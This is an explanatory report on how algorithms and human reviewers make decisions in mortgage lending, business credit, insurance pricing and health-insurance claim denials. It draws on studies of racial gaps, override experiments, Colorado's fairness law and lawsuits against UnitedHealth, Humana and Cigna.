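The systems did not use race, but they turned down Black applicants almost three times as often as white applicants because the groups differ in credit scores, debts and down payments. Lenders' decisions then widened the gap. By the same calculation as before, lenders denied about 11% of the Black applicants whom the systems had accepted, compared with about 6% of the white ones.

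Bhutta and colleagues measured racial and ethnic gaps in mortgage denials. Before adjustment, lenders denied Black applicants about nine percentage points more often than white applicants. Among applicants with the same automated underwriting recommendation, the gap was 4.3 points. It shrank to 2 points when the researchers also accounted for credit score, debts, down payment, income, the lender and other details. After the same adjustments, the gap with white applicants was 1.4 points for Asian applicants and 0.9 for Hispanic applicants. A well-known study of lending in Boston in the early 1990s had found a gap of about eight points for Black and Hispanic applicants together.

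Bhutta and colleagues argue that even the remaining two points overstate how often lenders treat equally qualified people differently because of race. They measured each lender's strictness by how often it denied white applicants with given characteristics. The unexplained gap between Black and white applicants was 3.8 points among the strictest third of lenders and 0.7 points among the least strict third. Strict lenders may apply the same tough rules to everyone on factors missing from the data, such as cash savings, and Black applicants may fail those rules more often. In a separate check on government-backed loans, stricter lenders had fewer borrowers fall behind on payments.

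This is reasonable evidence, but it leaves room for discrimination. Strict lenders override the system's acceptances more often, so they have more opportunities to treat people unequally. The systems take savings into account and treated Hispanic and Asian applicants almost the same as comparable white applicants, so savings and similar factors explain little of the gap for these groups. Lenders often attributed the extra denials in these groups to incomplete applications or facts they couldn't verify, and applicants are more likely to have these problems when they get less help from a loan officer. Black borrowers who got a mortgage were also more likely than similar white borrowers to report delays that forced them to redo paperwork.

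According to research described in a World Bank blog post, minority applicants were 1.6% less likely to be rejected when a minority loan officer handled their application than when a white officer did. Where lenders used automated underwriting, white officers made more loans to minority borrowers, and having a minority officer made less difference. Officers were not assigned at random, so their applicants may also have differed.

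The two-point gap also measures only one kind of unfairness. It leaves out the effects of rules that harm one group more without predicting default, and of earlier disadvantages in work or education that may have lowered someone's credit score. Bhutta and colleagues question whether lenders' stricter rules are fully justified when the government carries most of the credit risk.

### What people know that the software doesn't

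Costello and colleagues ran a field experiment with 428 suppliers that used Credit2B's recommended credit limits for their business customers. At the end of November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the suppliers got a slider that let them raise or lower each limit, with instructions to use it for their "expertise and private information". The other half continued to see a single fixed number. Both groups had the software's advice, so the experiment tested what extra discretion added to it.

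Over the next two months, suppliers with the slider had a 13% larger reduction in the share of credit not repaid on time. The benefit came mainly from private companies with no social media accounts, about which the software could find little information. The slider made no clear difference for public companies or for private companies that used social media.

Where several suppliers competed for the same customer, those with the slider had more late payments. But their total sales orders grew more, so they may have knowingly accepted some risk to win business. The software predicts only whether a customer will pay on time, while a supplier also cares about making the sale.

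The experiment has some weaknesses. Credit2B didn't record how suppliers moved the slider, so the researchers had to infer it from the amounts lent. Two months is a short time to judge credit, and Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

Local knowledge seems to help with mortgages too, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Why Lenders Needlessly Deny Tens of Thousands of Mortgage Applications*. In 2018 and 2019, loan officers in the borrower's own county rejected 3.6% of applications to buy a home, while officers based elsewhere rejected 5.6%. In the researchers' model, having a local officer raises the approval rate by 0.64 percentage points for home purchases and by 2.86 points for refinancing, where the raw gap was five points. Loans handled locally defaulted no more often. A local officer might know, for example, that a large employer in the area hires its long-term staff as contractors,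 whose income looks risky on paper.

### When the machine does better alone

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) studied a large US car lender that randomly assigned about 2 million loan applications either to human underwriters or to a program that decided without them. The lender made about 140,000 loans. Compared with the underwriters' loans, the program's loans earned 10.2% more profit, had a 6.8% lower default rate and carried an average interest rate 0.44 percentage points higher.

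The human underwriters did about as well as the program on simple, low-risk loans and much worse on complex ones. Their incentives also seem to have hurt their performance. Car dealers collect bids from several lenders, so an underwriter who offers a good rate is more likely to win the loan. This lender imposed extra restrictions and a higher rate on risky borrowers who wanted more than 125% of the car's value. Jansen and colleagues found that the underwriters favoured risky loans just below that limit and charged low rates for them. After three years, the default rate on loans in this range was eight percentage points lower for the program than for the underwriters.

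This is compatible with Costello and colleagues' finding that people helped most with the customers that were hardest to assess, because cases can be hard in different ways. A supplier that regularly deals with a small company may know things about it that aren't in any database. An underwriter at the car lender mostly had an application from a stranger, and a complicated file gave them more numbers to weigh but no information the program lacked.

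The car experiment tested the program as a replacement for people, so it can't show whether underwriters who saw the program's recommendation would have improved on it.

### Loan officers at a Chinese lender

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines that kind of review at a company in Zhejiang province that lends to small businesses. The company relied on loan officers until 2020, then let software decide alone. It brought officers back in mid-2023, partly because a 24% cap on interest rates stopped the software from charging risky borrowers more.

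The software uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to approve a loan, how much to lend, at what rate and for how long. The company then randomly assigns the application to an officer, who talks to the applicant online for about 30 minutes and makes the final decision. Chen and colleagues analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024.

| Average per loan | Software's recommendation | Officer's decision |
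| --- | --- | --- |
| Amount (yuan) | 126,947 | 161,846 |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Length of credit line | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
| Estimated profit (yuan) | 12,109 | 13,153 |

The software had recommended refusing 61% of these loans, which shows that officers were willing to override it on a large scale. The data contain only approved loans, however, so 61% is not the share of the software's refusals that officers overrode.

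The researchers estimate that the officers' decisions earned about 9% more profit per loan than the software's recommendations would have, although officers lowered the profit on about 43% of loans. On average, they raised profit as a share of the amount lent by only 0.21 percentage points. Even after the researchers capped extreme values, the worst decisions cost 23.6% of the amount lent and the best added 11.4%.

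The comparison depends on profits that nobody observed. Chen and colleagues assume that a borrower would have been equally likely to default on the software's terms. This may underestimate the software's profit because smaller loans are easier to repay, but the software's higher interest rates could have had the opposite effect. For loans the software would have refused, they assume the company would have lent the money to someone else at its average rate.

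The lender also almost always recovers the principal, partly by pressuring borrowers through their relatives and business contacts. Generous decisions could cost much more at a lender that often loses the principal.

The estimates are more useful for comparing the circumstances in which officers did better or worse:

| Circumstance | Difference in the officer's contribution, as a share of the amount lent |
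| --- | --- |
| Notes mention that family would support the borrower | +0.46 points |
| Notes are among the longest quarter | +0.37 points |
| Officer approved the loan during the busiest hours | −0.23 points |
| Officer approved it around a national holiday | −0.38 points |
| Officer was behind colleagues in number of approvals | −0.70 points |
| Officer and borrower come from the same hometown | −1.00 point |
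| Borrower also has loans from other lenders | −1.47 points |

Family support is an example of soft information, which is hard to put into a database and often comes out only in conversation. One officer noted that a client's two daughters had little debt and were willing to support the business. Such facts gave officers an advantage over the software, but a hometown connection or pressure to approve more loans harmed their decisions more than these facts typically improved them.

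Chen and colleagues attribute the poor results during busy hours and around holidays to mental fatigue. They take the last row of the table as a sign of algorithm aversion, reasoning that officers should know the software is better at complicated cases and leave its advice alone. This is a weak measure of aversion because it records a fact about the borrower rather than the officer's attitude, and an officer who respected the software might also misjudge a borrower with several debts. Their other measure, whether the officer asked to see documents that the software had already processed, is closer to the officer's behaviour. Such requests were associated with a loss of about 0.48 points, but asking for a document may also be a sensible check on a suspicious case.

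On 1 July 2024, the company began giving equal weight to the number of loans officers approved and the default rate on loans from the previous 12 months when evaluating them. It had previously looked mainly at the number of approvals. After the change, officers got more value from information about family support and business prospects, and hometown ties no longer had a clear effect.

But losses linked to algorithm aversion grew after the change, and fatigue had a clear effect only then. Officers whose pay depended on loan quality may have trusted their own judgement more and worked harder at each decision, which is tiring. The evidence comes from one company before and after a single date, and around the same time the company also separated the department that approves loans from the one that recruits borrowers.

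Encouraging loan officers to question the software might also help. In a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, described in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when the researchers encouraged them to evaluate AI recommendations critically.

### When lenders share the same rules

All these studies evaluate software one loan or one lender at a time. But Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's systems apply the same rules at thousands of lenders, so a change in one formula can affect the whole housing market.

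Johnson and Tzur-Ilan studied what happened when lenders began using these systems in the mid-1990s. Until then, underwriters had mostly applied written guidelines by hand. Freddie Mac's system, then called Loan Prospector, introduced new rules based on statistics about which borrowers had defaulted. Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter at first only automated the company's existing guidelines.

This difference created a natural experiment. Early users of both systems automated their work at about the same time, but only Freddie Mac's users got new rules. Lenders mostly chose the system of the company they already sold loans to, so their choice probably had little to do with the new rules. If lending changed more among early users of Freddie Mac's system, the new rules were the likely cause.

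The new rules let many people borrow more. Written guidelines typically limited debt payments to 36% of income, with some discretion, while Freddie Mac's system accepted up to 72% from borrowers with offsetting strengths such as good credit or large savings. For someone earning $5,000 a month, that raised the maximum monthly debt payments from $1,800 to $3,600.

Johnson and Tzur-Ilan compared loans in the same zip code and year. After adopting Freddie Mac's system, lenders made 17% more loans worth over 2.5 times the borrower's annual income, relative to early users of Fannie Mae's system. The increase occurred across income groups. Automation itself cut the time from application to closing by only about two days, a smaller effect than its supporters had hoped.

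House prices rose more where early users of Freddie Mac's system had a larger market share. In zip codes where their share was 4.4 percentage points higher, prices rose by an extra 1.8% by 1996 and 3.9% by 2000. Buyers who can borrow more can bid more, which raises prices if builders don't add enough homes. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan think expectations then amplified the effect, because people who had seen prices rise expected further increases and became willing to pay more. Some of the benefit of easier credit therefore went into higher prices instead of making homes more affordable.

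Foote, Loewenstein and Willen concluded in 2019 that underwriting technology did not affect house prices. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan say they reached a different result because they used differences between individual lenders to compare places with more and less exposure to the new rules. This makes their evidence on local prices more direct. They also argue that automated underwriting explains a large share of the national housing boom, but this is less certain because it extends estimates from a few early users to the whole country.

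The shared systems also made local mortgage and housing markets behave more alike. Two lenders that use the same system have similar standards and receive each rule change at the same time. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan measured how much the lending markets in each pair of counties overlapped, first counting every lender separately, then counting early users of the same system as one lender. Where the second method gave a higher overlap, lending and house prices in the two counties moved together more closely after adoption. A market with many small lenders can therefore behave as if it had a few large ones.

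An underwriter who reviews each file carefully can do little about this kind of risk. They can discover that one applicant overstated their income, but they can't tell from a single file that the debt limit is too loose for the whole country. The defaults that would reveal this may take years to appear, and by then thousands of other lenders will have made the same mistake. A lender can protect itself by setting stricter rules, but it will then turn away more applicants the shared system would have accepted.

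## Setting insurance prices

Many car and home insurers let software calculate a price and sell the policy without anyone looking at the customer's case, so no professional can defer to the price or override it. In mortgage lending, by contrast, an underwriter usually checks each application before the lender makes the loan. The human decisions in car and home insurance come earlier, when actuaries (specialists in estimating insurance costs) build the pricing model and regulators review it. Underwriters still adjust individual prices in commercial insurance, but there is little evidence on whether their changes improve the results.

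### From past claims to a quote

An insurer has to set a price before it knows what a policy will cost. Holvoet, Antonio and Henckaerts (2023), in *Neural networks for insurance pricing with frequency and severity data*, define the technical premium as the expected loss on the policy. Insurers often estimate this loss in two parts:

expected loss = expected claims per year × expected cost per claim

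Multiplying the expected number of claims by the expected cost per claim is valid if the number and cost of claims are independent, an assumption that *Boosting insights in insurance tariff plans with tree-based machine learning methods* (2019) states explicitly. The standard tool for estimating each part is a generalised linear model (GLM), a family that includes the logistic regression behind credit scorecards. A pricing GLM usually multiplies a base figure by a rating factor for each of the customer's characteristics, whereas a scorecard adds points.

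Suppose a 23-year-old with one recent accident drives less than average and owns a car that is expensive to repair (all the figures are invented):

| Step | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected claims per year | 0.05 × 1.5 (age) × 1.2 (accident) × 0.9 (low mileage) | 0.081 |
| Expected cost per claim | $5,000 × 1.2 (car) | $6,000 |
| Expected loss | 0.081 × $6,000 | $486 |
| With fixed expenses | $486 + $60 | $546 |
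| Price | $546 ÷ 0.75 | $728 |

The last step divides by 0.75 because commission and tax take 20% of the final price and the insurer's margin takes 5%. Without the accident, the same driver would pay $620.

### What newer models and data add

In a simple GLM, being 23 multiplies the expected number of claims by 1.5 regardless of the car. An actuary who suspects that young drivers are especially risky in powerful cars has to add a factor for that combination. As in credit scoring, decision-tree models can find such combinations automatically, but they don't produce a readable table.

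Holvoet and colleagues try to combine the accuracy of a neural network with the table of factors that a generalized linear model (GLM) provides. In one of their designs, a neural network corrects a GLM's predictions. They then fit a simpler GLM to approximate the network, which gives the insurer a table of factors. But more complex models aren't always more accurate. Holvoet and colleagues cite a comparison of 23 deep-learning models in which tree-based methods did better on data arranged in tables.

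Driving data, or telematics, lets an insurer measure behaviour such as hard braking. This is useful because claims are rare. If claims arrive at random, the driver in the example has a 92% chance of getting through a year without one, and a driver who is twice as risky has an 85% chance. A claim-free year therefore does little to tell them apart, while every trip provides data on how they drive. *A Portfolio-Anchored Frequency-Severity Risk Index for Trip and Driver Assessment* (2026) makes a similar case for driving data, but notes that individual trips aren't labelled by risk. Developers therefore have to decide which patterns count as dangerous.

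Insurers also use credit-based insurance scores, which predict claims rather than missed loan payments from entries in a credit report. According to consumer-group figures in InsuranceNewsNet's *Colorado Law Bars Insurance Discrimination By Data*, basic car insurance costs an average of $592 a year for a driver with excellent credit, $786 with fair credit and $1,020 with poor credit. Even with a perfect driving record, a driver with poor credit pays 72% more than one with excellent credit for the same coverage.

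### Pricing on willingness to pay

All these methods estimate what a customer will cost the insurer. An insurer can also estimate how much a customer will pay before leaving and adjust the price accordingly, which the industry calls price optimisation. Suppose two customers each have the $728 price from the example, and the insurer considers charging $800. After costs, commission and tax, it would make $36 on a policy priced at $728 and $94 on one priced at $800.

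| Customer (invented figures) | Chance of renewing at $728 | Chance of renewing at $800 | Expected profit at $728 | Expected profit at $800 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rarely compares prices | 95% | 90% | $35 | $85 |
| Often compares prices | 90% | 30% | $33 | $28 |

The insurer earns more by charging the first customer $800 and the second $728, although their expected claims are identical.

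*The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* summarises an article alleging that the US insurer Allstate used an algorithm to charge big spenders more. Allstate defended its method as more objective and mathematically rigorous than earlier ad hoc judgements.

A regulator who examines only the cost estimates can miss this kind of pricing. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) cites research showing that price optimisation can undo fairness corrections an insurer has made to its cost model.

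### Who can change the price

In personal insurance, a regulator often has the most power over the software. Washington, DC's Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking (DISB) explains in its *Report on Market Conduct Examination* that car insurers set premiums "mechanically", by applying a rate plan to each customer's details. DISB's actuaries review every plan to check that rates are not excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. Under *D.C. Code § 31-2703*, they must consider past and expected losses, expenses and a reasonable profit margin.

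When regulators approve a pricing plan they cannot evaluate, they in effect defer to the model for every customer. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report*, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents US state regulators, has said that most regulators lack the data to assess proposed rate changes properly and often approve them without review. By March 2026, 12 states were piloting a tool for gathering information about insurers' AI, according to NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence*.

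Insurance agents may still affect what a customer pays. DISB found that quotes from agents were lower than quotes through other channels, and that Black customers were less likely to get quotes from agents. It didn't establish why. Agents' quotes may be lower because agents know which insurer or discount suits a customer, or because they serve customers who are cheaper to insure.

Underwriters have more freedom in commercial insurance, where a factory or a shipping company may not resemble many past customers. *From art to science*, by the consultancy McKinsey, advises insurers to treat the model's price as guidance and let underwriters depart from it. Underwriting for small businesses is becoming more like underwriting for personal insurance. McKinsey's *How data and analytics are redefining excellence in P&C underwriting* describes an insurer whose software quotes and issues policies in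 minutes instead of days, and says insurers can send only complex cases to underwriters.

There is little evidence on how often commercial underwriters override a model's price, or with what results. In an article for Carrier Management (2015), an executive at the insurer Zurich described the company's target for 90% of its commercial underwriters to price the same account within 5% of one another. This target measures only consistency, so underwriters who all followed the same wrong price would meet it.

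Overrides are hard to evaluate even with an insurer's internal data. An underwriter may cut a price to keep a client while accepting the model's risk estimate. If the underwriter raises the price and the client goes elsewhere, the insurer never learns what the client's claims would have been. The best guide is probably the experiment by Costello and colleagues, in which a random half of suppliers could adjust the software's credit limits. An insurer could run a similar test by letting a random half of its underwriters change prices, then comparing the two groups' sales and claims over several years.

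### How many insurers use AI

NAIC has published surveys of four kinds of insurer:

| Type of insurance | Published | Insurers that responded | Use, plan to use or plan to explore AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car | December 2022 | 193 | 88% |
| Home | August 2023 | 194 | 70% |
| Life | December 2023 | 161 | 58% |
| Health | May 2025 | 93 | 92% |

The last column includes insurers that were only planning to explore AI. Among health insurers, 84% were already using it, according to NAIC. The health figure isn't comparable with the car and home figures, because the health survey counted GLMs as AI and the car and home surveys did not (NAIC, 2025). A car insurer that priced every policy with a GLM could truthfully have reported using no AI. The first three surveys are also several years old, so they probably understate current use.

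Insurers that use AI do not necessarily use it to set prices. In a breakdown for home insurers in InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC*, 54% reported using AI for claims, 47% for underwriting and 35% for rating, which sets the price. NAIC found that car and home insurers mostly built their own pricing and underwriting models, while outside vendors built about half of their marketing models.

### When a permitted factor stands in for race

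Like automated mortgage underwriting, a pricing model can produce racial gaps without using race. DISB cites figures showing that about 74% of white US households own their homes, compared with 45% of Black and Latino households. If the groups would otherwise pay the same, a 10% discount for homeowners lowers the average price by 7.4% for white households and 4.5% for Black and Latino ones.

Whether a discount for homeowners is a proxy for race depends on why homeownership predicts claims. If homeowners claim less than renters within each racial group, the discount reflects a real difference in cost. But if homeowners and renters of the same race claim equally often, and claim rates differ between racial groups for some other reason, homeownership predicts claims only because it is correlated with race. Researchers can check this by estimating the effect of homeownership with and without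 race in the model. If the effect shrinks when they add race, homeownership was partly standing in for it. Removing race from the data doesn't prevent this, and *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) warns that machine-learning models can effectively reconstruct a forbidden trait from neutral variables.

DISB (2024) measured the combined effect of all such factors on car insurance premiums in Washington, using policies from 2019 to 2021 with one driver and one car. Insurers don't record race, so the researchers inferred it from names and addresses. Black drivers paid an average of $1,031 a year, compared with $705 for white drivers. The $326 gap fell only to $271 after the researchers accounted for age, driving record, coverage limits and several other factors.

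They could also compare premiums with losses for 237,595 of the policies:

| Inferred race | Average premium | Average loss | Losses per dollar of premium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | $710 | $256 | $0.36 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | $735 | $280 | $0.38 |
| Hispanic | $859 | $370 | $0.43 |
| Black | $1,024 | $612 | $0.60 |

On average, Black drivers paid $314 more for insurance than white drivers, but their claims cost insurers $355 more. The price difference was therefore no larger than the difference in claims would justify.

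The study shows that something in the rate plans is correlated with race, but it can't identify what. DISB did not collect credit scores, homeownership discounts or car values. Past claims probably explain little of the $271 gap. In the limited claims history DISB had, each claim added only about $30 to the next premium, and more than 80% of drivers in every group had no claims.

### Expected cost and fairness

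Insurers argue that prices should follow expected cost. NAMIC, a trade association of US insurers, said in response to the DC study that insurers compete by matching rates to risk, and that the study did not show unfair discrimination. Competition makes it hard for one insurer to price any other way. If it charged high-risk and low-risk drivers the same, a rival could offer the low-risk drivers a better price and leave it with the customers who cost the most to insure.

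In the Consumer Federation of America's *Landmark Washington Report on Unintentional Bias Finds Racial Premium Gap* (2024), the group's director of insurance called for changes to prevent the unfairness the study had found, and pointed out that drivers can't refuse to buy insurance because the District requires it. Claims may reflect wealth as well as driving. DISB notes that wealthier drivers can pay for small losses without claiming, are more likely to have off-street parking, and probably drive on better roads.

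The figures from Washington support the insurers' argument about group averages, but they don't justify every rating factor. A careful driver with poor credit may pay hundreds of dollars more because other people with poor credit make more claims. DISB would accept factors with a "rational explanation", such as hard braking. For other factors, it proposes weighing how well each one predicts claims against how far it acts as a proxy for race.

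An insurance industry representative told Congress in 2023 that studies had linked credit scores directly to hard braking and acceleration. If driving style is the main reason credit scores predict claims, insurers with good driving data should have little need for the scores. If the scores still predict claims among people who drive alike, they must reflect something else, such as whether someone can afford to repair a dent without claiming.

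### Colorado's law

Colorado has tried to define when such a gap becomes unlawful. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 21-169* (2021) covers external consumer data, including credit scores, homeownership, education and shopping habits, and the models that use them. An insurer discriminates unfairly if:

- its data or model is correlated with a protected trait, such as race, sex or disability;
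- using it leads to a disproportionately negative outcome for that group; and
- the outcome goes beyond what the insurer's losses and costs reasonably explain.

The third condition allows much of the actuarial defence, because a price gap that matches a difference in claims doesn't by itself break the law. The law doesn't cover most commercial insurance, and it requires insurers to test traditional underwriting practices only if a model combines them with external data.

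The law also required the state's insurance commissioner to write rules on how insurers can show that they have tested for discrimination. The state began with life insurers, and in August 2025 it extended its rules on governance and risk management to car and health insurers. Actuarial Review reports that these rules explicitly count driving data as external data, and that insurers had to comply fully by July 2026.

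In September 2023, Colorado published draft testing rules that would have required life insurers to infer applicants' race and check each year for gaps in approvals and prices. The life insurance industry proposed its own version in June 2024, according to *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026). In June 2026, the state reissued a bulletin confirming that it still had not adopted testing standards. Life, car and health insurers therefore don't yet have to describe any such tests in their annual reports, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*.

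Which insurers pass could depend on the test used. Huang and Hooker analysed quotes from 2017 by 34 Illinois car insurers, all for the same hypothetical driver, a 30-year-old teacher with excellent credit and no accidents. In zip codes where at least half the residents were not white, the quotes were $34 to $158 a year higher than in white zip codes with comparable risk. They then estimated how strongly the state's figure for local claim costs predicted each insurer's prices, with and without the area's racial makeup in the model.

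Huang and Hooker's corrected formula flagged 16 of the 34 insurers for proxy discrimination, while the usual statistical formula flagged none. The usual formula assumes the two estimates come from separate data, but both use the same prices, so it greatly overstates the uncertainty in the difference between them. The result doesn't prove that the 16 insurers discriminated. The quotes covered one type of driver, and insurers objected that the state's claim figures were a poor substitute for their own risk models.

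Other states may act too. *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes a proposal that would also require insurers to be able to stop unauthorised actions by AI.

The Colorado General Assembly passed a broader law on automated decisions, *Senate Bill 26-189*, in May 2026. From January 2027, it will let people ask for human review of some decisions that go against them. But insurers covered by the 2021 law automatically count as complying with the new one in their insurance business, so the new law gives drivers no right to have a person review an automated quote.

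## Insurers' decisions on claims and care

Before a US health insurer refuses to pay for care on medical grounds, one of its doctors usually has to review the case, because many states require it. The dispute over insurers' software is therefore mostly about whether the doctors really review the cases. Patients have sued UnitedHealth, Humana and Cigna over this. Since January 2026 the US government has also been testing AI-assisted reviews in Medicare, its insurance programme for people who are 65 or older or have a disability.

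Most public information about the insurers' systems comes from journalists, former employees and plaintiffs' lawyers. The companies deny the main accusations, and the courts have not yet decided whether they are true.

### nH Predict and the length of a stay

Many older patients leave hospital too weak to go home and spend some weeks in a nursing facility. If they belong to a Medicare Advantage plan, a private alternative to traditional Medicare, their insurer decides how long to pay. nH Predict, a program from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, estimates how long a patient will need this care. Patients suing Humana say that company also used nH Predict.

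The news site STAT reported in 2023 that nH Predict matches a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with those of similar people in a database of about six million. It then estimates the patient's length of stay and generates a target discharge date.

The length of past stays is a questionable measure of need, just as past spending was in the care-management software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. Patients go home when they have recovered or when their insurer stops paying. If insurers often stopped paying too early, a program trained on those stays will predict stays that are too short. Even a good prediction is wrong for many individuals. If half of similar patients need more than 20 days, an insurer that stops paying for everyone's care on day 20 stops too soon for half of them.

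UnitedHealth says that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions, but is a guide that helps staff tell families and care providers what help a patient may need. In its plan terms, the company promises that clinical staff and physicians will make the decisions, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. The patients suing UnitedHealth allege that it broke this promise by using nH Predict to deny care.

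A patient who disagrees with a Medicare Advantage insurer can appeal in four steps, ending with a possible review by the Medicare Appeals Council, according to a Humana court filing that McKnight's describes. A nursing-facility patient who loses the early rounds has to leave or pay for the bed while the appeal continues.

### PxDx and the 1.2-second review

Cigna's PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", deals with bills for tests and treatments that patients have already had. It is much simpler than nH Predict, and Cigna (2025) denies in its answer to the lawsuit that it is an "algorithm" at all. In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how it works, using internal documents and interviews with former employees:

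1. A doctor's office sends Cigna a claim with a code for the procedure and a code for the diagnosis.
2. The software compares the two codes with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna accepts that procedure.
3. If the codes match, Cigna pays automatically.
4. If they don't, the software marks the claim for denial and sends it to a medical director, a doctor who works for Cigna.
5. The medical director signs, often for a whole batch of claims at once, and the patient gets a letter saying that the procedure was not medically necessary.

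The patient can appeal to Cigna and, under some plans, to an outside reviewer. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, did both after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test. The test had found a deficiency, but a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside doctor ruled in van Terheyden's favour seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

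According to the documents that ProPublica obtained, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, the same work would have taken 25,000 hours, which is about two months of full-time work for 70 doctors. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed.

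Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say that doctors reject claims without examining them. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides of the lawsuit filed, Cigna's lawyers also call the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. They write that medical directors review the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information, and approve the denial only if they agree with it.

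Nobody could read all of that in 1.2 seconds, but a doctor might not need to read it again for every claim. If 50 claims pair the same test with the same diagnosis, reading the policy once may be enough to see that it excludes all 50. But a doctor who checks only the policy can't notice that one of the patients has a second illness that the treating doctor's office forgot to code.

Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built PxDx, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed its denials. If he is right, the medical directors deferred to the software in the strict sense, because they made no check that could have changed the decision. The denials may still have been correct. Muney also said PxDx simply let Cigna identify, at low cost, claims it had a right to deny.

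### Why a 90% reversal rate is not an error rate

The patients suing UnitedHealth allege that more than 90% of appeals against nH Predict denials succeed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. It is tempting to conclude that nine denials in ten are wrong. But if so few patients appeal, the reversal rate says almost nothing about the other denials. The table below assumes that 90% of appeals succeed and that every successful appeal reveals a wrong denial:

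| Share of denials that patients appeal | Successful appeals per 10,000 denials | Error rate if all the other denials were right | Error rate if all the other denials were wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2% | 18 | 0.18% | 99.98% |
| 5% | 450 | 4.5% | 99.5% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 45% | 95% |
| 100% | 9,000 | 90% | 90% |

The 5% row matches Cigna's own estimate, in a document that ProPublica saw, of how many people would appeal a PxDx denial.

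Patients who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, so the true error rate is likely below 90%. But some people with good cases are too ill to appeal, don't know they can, or would rather pay a small bill than argue. A successful appeal also doesn't always mean the first decision was careless. Cigna's lawyers say its medical directors overturn denials when an appeal includes information that establishes medical necessity, and the first reviewer may not have had that information.

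US Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers made a cautious version of the 90% argument in a letter to Cigna that ProPublica reported on. She cited an overturn rate of about 80% for certain prior authorization denials, and wrote that if the rate for PxDx was similar, patients were paying for care that Cigna should have covered. Prior authorization is an insurer's approval of a treatment before the patient has it, so those denials may differ greatly from denials over mismatched codes on a bill for a blood test.

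An insurer could estimate how often its denials are wrong by having independent doctors review a random sample of them with the full patient files. A sample of 400 would give the error rate to within about five percentage points. The doctors should also review some approvals, since an insurer that never wrongly denies a claim may be paying for a lot of useless care.

### How a reviewer who doubts the software can still defer

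Automation bias is one cause of deference, but a reviewer who distrusts the software may still follow it because the job discourages disagreement.

The patients suing Humana allege that the company set staff a target of keeping stays within 1% of the length nH Predict had projected. Humana calls the lawsuit's claims false. If the target existed and applied to each patient, it left almost no room for judgement, since 1% of a 20-day stay is less than five hours. If it applied to a case manager's average, it left a little more. A case manager whose 100 patients were projected to stay a total of 2,000 days could go over by 20 days. One patient who needed two extra weeks would use 14 of those days, and the case manager would soon have to send someone else home early to make up the time.

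A target like this also makes the program look accurate. If an insurer stops paying on the projected day and the patient goes home, the prediction is recorded as correct. The target would then partly explain a high rate of agreement between projected and actual stays.

Review quotas put doctors under time pressure. A doctor who had to clear 2,000 claims in an eight-hour day would have 14.4 seconds for each, and spending five minutes on a suspected mistake would delay about 20 other claims. ProPublica did not report a fixed quota at Cigna, but found that medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases. A doctor who opened files would look slow on the scorecard, and nothing in ProPublica's description suggests that it gave credit for finding a wrong denial.

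Because few patients appeal, reviewers get little of the feedback that might change their minds. Suppose Cigna's doctors wrongly deny 1,000 claims of $300 each. If 5% of the patients appeal and 90% of them win, Cigna has to pay 45 claims, or $13,500, and keeps $286,500. The doctors learn of only 45 of their 1,000 mistakes. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who did not work on PxDx, told ProPublica that from a cost perspective it makes sense to deny claims and see which ones come back on appeal.

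This evidence does not prove that reviewers at Humana or Cigna disagreed with the software and signed anyway. If they did, teaching them about automation bias would not help much, and the companies would instead have to change the reviewers' targets, the time they are given or how they are scored.

### The three lawsuits

In all three cases, the plaintiffs want to represent other members of the insurer's plans as well as themselves, which requires a judge to certify a class. No judge had done so by the summer of 2026.

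In February 2025, a judge in the Minnesota case against UnitedHealth dismissed several claims but let the patients continue with those for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith. These claims depend on the promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. UnitedHealth then asked to limit the first exchange of evidence to whether it had used nH Predict instead of physicians for the named plaintiffs. The judge refused that September, according to Becker's Payer Issues.

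On 9 March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a broad set of documents. They include internal records on whether the company designed the technology to override doctors' clinical judgement, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. These records could be more informative than the reversal rate, especially if they show how often staff departed from the projected date and what happened to those who did.

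In August 2026 the two sides were arguing over UnitedHealth's request to add a new defence more than a year after the deadline. The defence relies on the filed-rate doctrine, which can block lawsuits that would in effect change a price a regulator has accepted. In the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the patients' lawyers argue that UnitedHealth has no good excuse for the delay.

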